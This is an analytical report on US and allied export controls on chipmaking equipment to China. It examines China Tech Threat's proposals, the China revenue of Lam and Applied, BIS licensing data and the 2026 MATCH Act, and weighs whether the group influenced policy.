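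The committee said Lam "may have shifted" sales from one set of customers to the other. The timing is consistent with this, but a company equipping a new fab buys a lot of equipment at once, so Lam's figures would look much the same if these customers had simply been building fabs then. Tokyo Electron's sales moved in the same direction, but by much less.

The committee also published newer licensing figures for SMIC. From January 2021 to December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without action, and 32 were still pending. Another toolmaker got approval for 39 of its 66 applications. These approval rates, 56 and 59 percent, are well below the 91 percent in the five months of data that Ferry and Layton used, but the older data covered every exporter rather than just two companies.

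### Sales in 2025 and 2026

China's share of the toolmakers' revenue has fallen since 2024, but their sales there have not always fallen. Lam is the clearest example. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026) reported that China provided 35 percent of Lam's revenue in the quarter to 27 September 2026, down from 43 percent a year earlier. The share fell because Lam's total revenue grew faster than its Chinese sales, which rose by about 25 percent over that year, from roughly $2.3 billion to $2.89 billion. In the latest quarter, Lam earned more than half of what it had earned in China in the whole of fiscal 2022.

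The figures also vary widely from quarter to quarter. In the June 2026 quarter, China provided only 26 percent, or about $1.7 billion, of the $6.72 billion in revenue that Lam Research (2026) reported. In late 2025 Lam had expected new export restrictions to cost it about $600 million in 2026 and to bring China below 30 percent of revenue, according to the investment site Alpha Spread. China's share was in line with that forecast in the June quarter but well above it in the September quarter. Lam still says that American licensing rules have reduced its sales in China and exposed it to more foreign competition.

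Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said that China provided 28 percent of the company's revenue from chipmaking systems and services in fiscal 2025, and 25 percent in the final quarter, according to a call transcript from MarketBeat (2025). Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials Stock Fell Over 4% After Hours Despite Q4 Beat* put China's share of total revenue at 29 percent in that quarter, down from a peak of 45 percent in early fiscal 2024. Dickerson said changes in trade rules had shrunk the market open to the company.

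Applied has since grown quickly on demand for AI chips. Its revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $10.41 billion, 53 percent more than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). If its Chinese sales had stayed at the previous year's level of about $2 billion, China's share of revenue would have dropped from 29 percent to 19 percent. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that export controls are working.

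The House committee found that ASML's share had fallen to 24 percent by the first quarter of 2025. Early data for that year suggested that ASML and Tokyo Electron were selling less to restricted companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. Only Lam's recent figures come from late 2026, so the figures do not show which of the five companies now depends most on China.

Chinese competitors are taking some of the business too. The committee says Chinese toolmakers raised their share of the domestic market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. The brokerage Huatai Securities estimated their share at 21 percent for the second quarter of 2025, according to Caixin Global.

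### Machines made in Singapore and Malaysia

American toolmakers could once sell China some machines made in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to more equipment made abroad, including in Malaysia. The House committee noted that these rules still cover fewer types of machine than the rules for equipment made in the United States, so where a company builds a machine can still affect whether it needs a licence.

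Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026) announced a new $500 million campus in Singapore that more than doubles its advanced cleanroom space there. Applied said the expansion was meant to support the building of AI infrastructure worldwide, and a bigger factory is not in itself evidence of more sales to China. It is unclear how much of their Chinese business the American companies now supply from Singapore and Malaysia.

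The revenue figures in *Cash Over Country* and the House report count sales by the customer's location, so they include machines shipped directly from Singapore or Malaysia to China. American export statistics leave those machines out. If toolmakers move production to Southeast Asia, recorded US exports to China can fall while the companies' sales to China stay the same.

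## What controls did the group want, and how did governments, industry and the press respond?

In 2020 China Tech Threat asked the US government to put three Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List. By 2023 it wanted American toolmakers to stop selling to every Chinese chipmaker, including those that made only legacy chips. The government has since adopted some of these proposals, and in December 2026 Congress was close to adopting more. There is no clear evidence that the group caused either.

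### From three companies to a whole industry

Layton arrived at her 2020 proposal by sorting the work of ten organisations into three camps. She put five under "No Restrictions", including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, and SEMI, the trade association for toolmakers. The American Enterprise Institute and the National Bureau of Asian Research, which wanted to end or reduce technology trade with China, went under "Technology Decoupling". She chose the third camp, the "Balanced Approach", which she found in work by CSET, CSIS and President Obama's science advisers.

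The first label was unfair to at least one of the five, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. By Layton's own summary, the foundation accepted export controls where the United States was the only producer and wanted allies to act together in other cases.

The main idea in the Balanced Approach came from James Lewis of CSIS. He proposed blocking equipment sales to Chinese companies but allowing sales to American and Japanese firms with fabs in China. Layton's version mentioned only American firms. Taken literally, it would have cut off Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that make memory chips in China.

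Her formal recommendation was much narrower than Lewis's. She asked BIS to list SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and other companies with ties to the Chinese armed forces, although she counted some 90 fabs in China, most of them Chinese-owned. But she described the Balanced Approach as a measure to take "in the interim" while Washington considered decoupling, and she wanted American companies to move their fabs out of China over time. The group's later demands were therefore a smaller change than they appear from the two lists of recommendations.

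In *Cash Over Country*, Ferry and Layton made four requests about exports:

- The US government should stop American toolmakers from selling Chinese companies any technology for making chips, including legacy chips.
- BIS should refuse further licences for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, had said the company might use licences to win back some of the business it had lost to the October 2022 controls.
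- The United States, Japan and the Netherlands should apply a presumption of denial to all controlled technology going to China.
- The Commerce Department should stop exports of the software that Chinese companies use to design legacy chips.

They also wanted the government to spend part of its CHIPS Act subsidies on legacy chip production in the United States.

The export requests leave a gap, because the ban on legacy equipment would bind only American companies, while Japan and the Netherlands would restrict only technology that was already under control. Tokyo Electron could have kept selling uncontrolled etching and deposition machines to the fabs that Applied and Lam had to stop supplying. The presumption of denial would extend well beyond chipmaking to every kind of controlled technology. It would also affect foreign-owned fabs in China, since it depends on where the goods are going.

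### What would the controls cost?

Layton argued in 2020 that listing SMIC, YMTC and CXMT would have "limited impact on US balance sheets" because American toolmakers sold little to China. But according to the company accounts she and Ferry later used, Applied, Lam and KLA sold $7.5 billion of equipment and services in China in fiscal 2018, more than twice what they sold in the United States. Losing only the three Chinese customers would have cost them less than that, but Layton did not estimate how much less.

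In 2023, Ferry and Layton told lawmakers not to worry about the cost of a presumption of denial. They cited a BIS figure of $1.5 billion for controlled technology shipped to China in 2021, about 1 percent of American exports to the country. That figure doesn't measure the cost of their main proposal, because it leaves out machines that companies could ship without a licence. It also predates the October 2022 controls, which required licences for more equipment.

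The three American toolmakers' sales in China in fiscal 2022 were $15.3 billion, about ten times the BIS figure. A ban would have cost them less than that, since some of the machines went to foreign-owned fabs. The House committee's data for 2024 allow a better estimate. Majority state-owned companies provided 69 percent of the China revenue of all five toolmakers. If the share was the same for the three American companies, whose China revenue was roughly $20 billion, a ban would have cost them about $14 billion a year in sales to state-owned companies, plus their sales to private Chinese chipmakers.

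The toolmakers might recover some of this elsewhere. Researchers at CSET, whose work Layton summarised in 2020, expected controls to move chip production to democratic countries, where new fabs would need machines too, and thought the toolmakers would lose little or no revenue in the long run. But they were writing about advanced chips, and they estimated that China had only 3 percent of the world's high-end capacity. The argument is weaker for legacy chips. Ferry and Layton expected China to build far more legacy capacity than the world needed, and chipmakers elsewhere would have no reason to replace the surplus fabs.

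SEMI's main objection was that lost sales would reduce spending on research, and so weaken national security. Layton replied that toolmakers could pay for research with revenue from anywhere, and that the government could help. This is true, but toolmakers would not necessarily replace lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere. Her criticism of a Boston Consulting Group study for the SIA was stronger. The study estimated that restrictions could cut America's share of the world chip market from 47 percent to as little as 30 percent, but, as she pointed out, it did not estimate how much American companies would lose if China used their technology to overtake them.

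None of the group's estimates accounted for Chinese retaliation. The consultancy Eurasia Group had warned of it in 2020, and Layton answered that retaliation would show China was not a fair trading partner. American companies would still bear the cost, even if that is true. In April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the state-run People's Daily Online.

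### Would other suppliers fill the gap?

SEMI also argued that Chinese customers would buy from companies in countries with looser rules, so controls would eliminate American jobs without slowing China. Layton thought the three governments could prevent this by acting together, because their companies made about 90 percent of advanced equipment. She added that Washington could hardly ask the Dutch to withhold ASML's machines from China while American companies kept selling theirs.

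Both had a point. After 2022 the American toolmakers' sales to already restricted Chinese companies fell by more than half, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled. But not all of the foreign increase replaced American sales, because a fab cannot use an ASML lithography machine in place of a Lam etching machine. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied, so its $1.23 billion in sales to the restricted companies in 2024 is a better guide to how much business the Americans could have lost. Even that is an upper limit, because some customers would have chosen the Japanese machines anyway.

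The House committee reached much the same conclusion as the group had in 2023. Reuters reported that the committee wanted the United States and its allies to adopt broad bans on equipment sales to China instead of restricting particular chipmakers. The committee's proposal included the allies from the start, unlike Ferry and Layton's proposed ban on legacy equipment.

A fourth source of supply is China itself, whose toolmakers held an estimated 21 percent of their home market by mid-2025. Beijing has also told chipmakers that at least half the equipment in any new capacity must be Chinese, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, but it has not published the rule. Fintool's *China Mandates 50% Domestic Equipment for Chipmakers, Threatening $18B in US Sales* (2025), which relayed the Reuters report, said that companies seeking approval for a new or larger fab had to prove through their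 purchasing tenders that they met the threshold. The $18 billion in the headline is the three American companies' combined revenue from China. They would not lose all of it, because the rule covers only new capacity and allows up to half the equipment to be foreign.

Opponents of controls can reasonably say that American restrictions made Chinese fabs look for suppliers that Washington could not cut off. John VerWey, who wrote a paper for the US International Trade Commission that Layton reviewed in 2020, thought further restrictions would strengthen China's resolve, although he accepted that earlier ones had slowed its progress. Layton replied that China was determined to become self-sufficient whatever Washington did.

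The market figures cannot settle this argument, because Chinese toolmakers would gain under either explanation. China's plans for self-sufficiency predate the main controls. Its toolmakers also gained share between 2020 and 2022, when American companies were selling more to China every year, so a lack of foreign machines cannot be the whole explanation. But by 2021, fab managers who could still buy American machines had seen the United States restrict sales to Huawei and SMIC, and had good reason to test Chinese alternatives.

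The 50 percent rule weakens the commercial case against controls, since American companies stand to lose part of the market even if Washington does nothing. It also makes controls less effective the longer governments wait, at least for the kinds of machines that Chinese companies can make.

### What governments did

By December 2026 BIS had listed two of the three companies that Layton named in 2020, but the US government had not adopted the broader controls that the group proposed in 2023:

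| Request | Year | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put SMIC on the Entity List | 2020 | BIS did so in December 2020 |
| Put YMTC on the Entity List | 2020 | BIS did so in December 2022 |
| Put CXMT on the Entity List | 2020 | No clear evidence of a listing; a bill in Congress would restrict all its fabs |
| Ban American tools for all Chinese chipmakers | 2023 | Not in force; Lam alone sold $2.89 billion in China in its latest quarter |
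| Presumption of denial by the US, Japan and the Netherlands | 2023 | No sign of an agreement covering all controlled technology |

American allies had started to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment before *Cash Over Country* appeared. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Dutch government had by then announced that some of ASML's immersion lithography machines would need licences from that September. Under these rules, ASML could still ship many machines to China in 2024.

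When BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption avoided conflict with both governments but preserved much of the difference between American and allied controls.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, went further against one company. It ordered toolmakers, including Applied, Lam and KLA, to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to a Reuters report relayed in investingLive's *The OpenAI report today hit chipmakers hard and now there is this* (2026). A Hua Hong subsidiary was preparing to make 7-nanometre chips in Shanghai, which only SMIC had done before in China. Ferry and Layton had named Hua Hong in 2023 as one of the successes of China's chip programme, and its progress supports their warning that Chinese companies would move from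 older chips to newer ones. But the government was still acting because of advanced chips, and did not adopt the group's view that legacy production was a threat in itself.

### The MATCH Act

The proposal closest to what the group wanted is the MATCH Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced on 2 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, and it had 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

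As introduced, the bill would ban sales to anywhere in China of "chokepoint" equipment, essential machines that China cannot make itself. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures, and says the ban would cover both advanced and legacy production. The bill would also restrict all fabs run by SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong and Huawei, whatever they make. Supporters argue that these companies could otherwise buy machines for an older fab and move them to a newer one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

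The bill would give allies 150 days to bring their rules into line. If they made no progress, the United States would control foreign machines that contain American components or rely on American software or technology, according to Sen. Ricketts's office (2026). This would restrict foreign suppliers much more forcefully than anything proposed in *Cash Over Country*. But the bill is milder than the group's plan in one respect, because a Chinese chipmaker outside the five named companies could still buy American machines that are not chokepoints.

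Lawmakers have softened some of the text. Tom's Hardware reported a concession on cryogenic etching, but noted that BIS already restricts those tools for advanced fabs. The lithography ban, the 150-day deadline and the list of five companies remain. An amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June would have officials consult allies when choosing which machines and fabs to control. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the latest version requires ASML and others to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version banned servicing outright.

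Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that supporters moved in July to attach the MATCH Act and two bills about AI chips to the annual defence bill. Faisal wrote that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Scott gave it on 3 December. The next day, the MATCH Act was likely to pass but was not yet law, because negotiators had not released the final defence bill.

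The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then called the bill "extremely unwise" and announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". In 2020, Layton wrote that the cost of coordinating controls among the three countries would be small. She assumed that the allies already broadly agreed with Washington, which was more plausible for a few of the most advanced machines than for the older ones ASML now sells to China in large numbers.

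The bill could make it harder for South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix to upgrade their plants in China, but it would slow their Chinese competitors, CXMT and YMTC, according to 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*. Micron, one of the group's reported funders, would also benefit if CXMT and YMTC slowed down.

### Did the group influence any of this?

Later policy overlapped with the group's requests, but that is not good evidence of influence, because others had made many of the same proposals first. BIS designated SMIC a military end user shortly before Layton's first paper appeared. Her own review of the debate shows that Lewis had already called for restrictions on equipment for YMTC, and that Eurasia Group had named SMIC, YMTC and CXMT as possible additions to the Entity List. Ferry and Layton's proposal for a presumption of denial followed a bill that Senators Marco Rubio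 and Roger Wicker had already introduced.

The group may still have helped by keeping the subject in front of congressional staff, but neither a lawmaker's account nor a draft that borrowed the group's wording has come to light to show that it did. The MATCH Act came more than two years after the group's last known work. The House committee's October 2025 investigation is a likelier source for the bill, since it documented the gap between American and allied rules that the bill tries to close.

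### How the industry and the press responded

It is unclear whether Applied, Lam, KLA, SEMI or the SIA replied to the group directly. In 2020 Layton criticised arguments that SEMI and the SIA had already published for other purposes. She said SEMI had called national security an "excuse", but it was President Trump who had used the word, in a remark that SEMI thanked him for in a letter.

The companies have since made general statements about export controls, mostly to investors. In early 2025 Lam warned that licence requirements were "likely to" harm its sales in China, where its quarterly revenue had fallen 10 percent in a year to $1.4 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Companies must disclose such risks to shareholders, so the warning was not a response to China Tech Threat.

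Ferry and Layton thought the toolmakers were making their case in private. They pointed out that Richard Ashooh, a senior Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, left in 2020 to run government affairs at Lam, and cited a report in The Economist that toolmakers wanted fewer restrictions on less advanced machines. This evidence shows that the companies had access to officials and an interest in looser rules, but not that they changed any particular decision. Layton's complaint that small, organised interests tend to beat the general public could also apply to her own group, if Dell and Micron did fund it.

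Much of the favourable attention came from sources close to the group: Layton's Forbes columns, the Coalition for a Prosperous America, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which Layton has advised. The two detailed journalistic investigations, by Ford and by NOTUS, focused on who paid for the group and how it operated. They gave readers good reason to check its claims, but did not test its figures on equipment sales.
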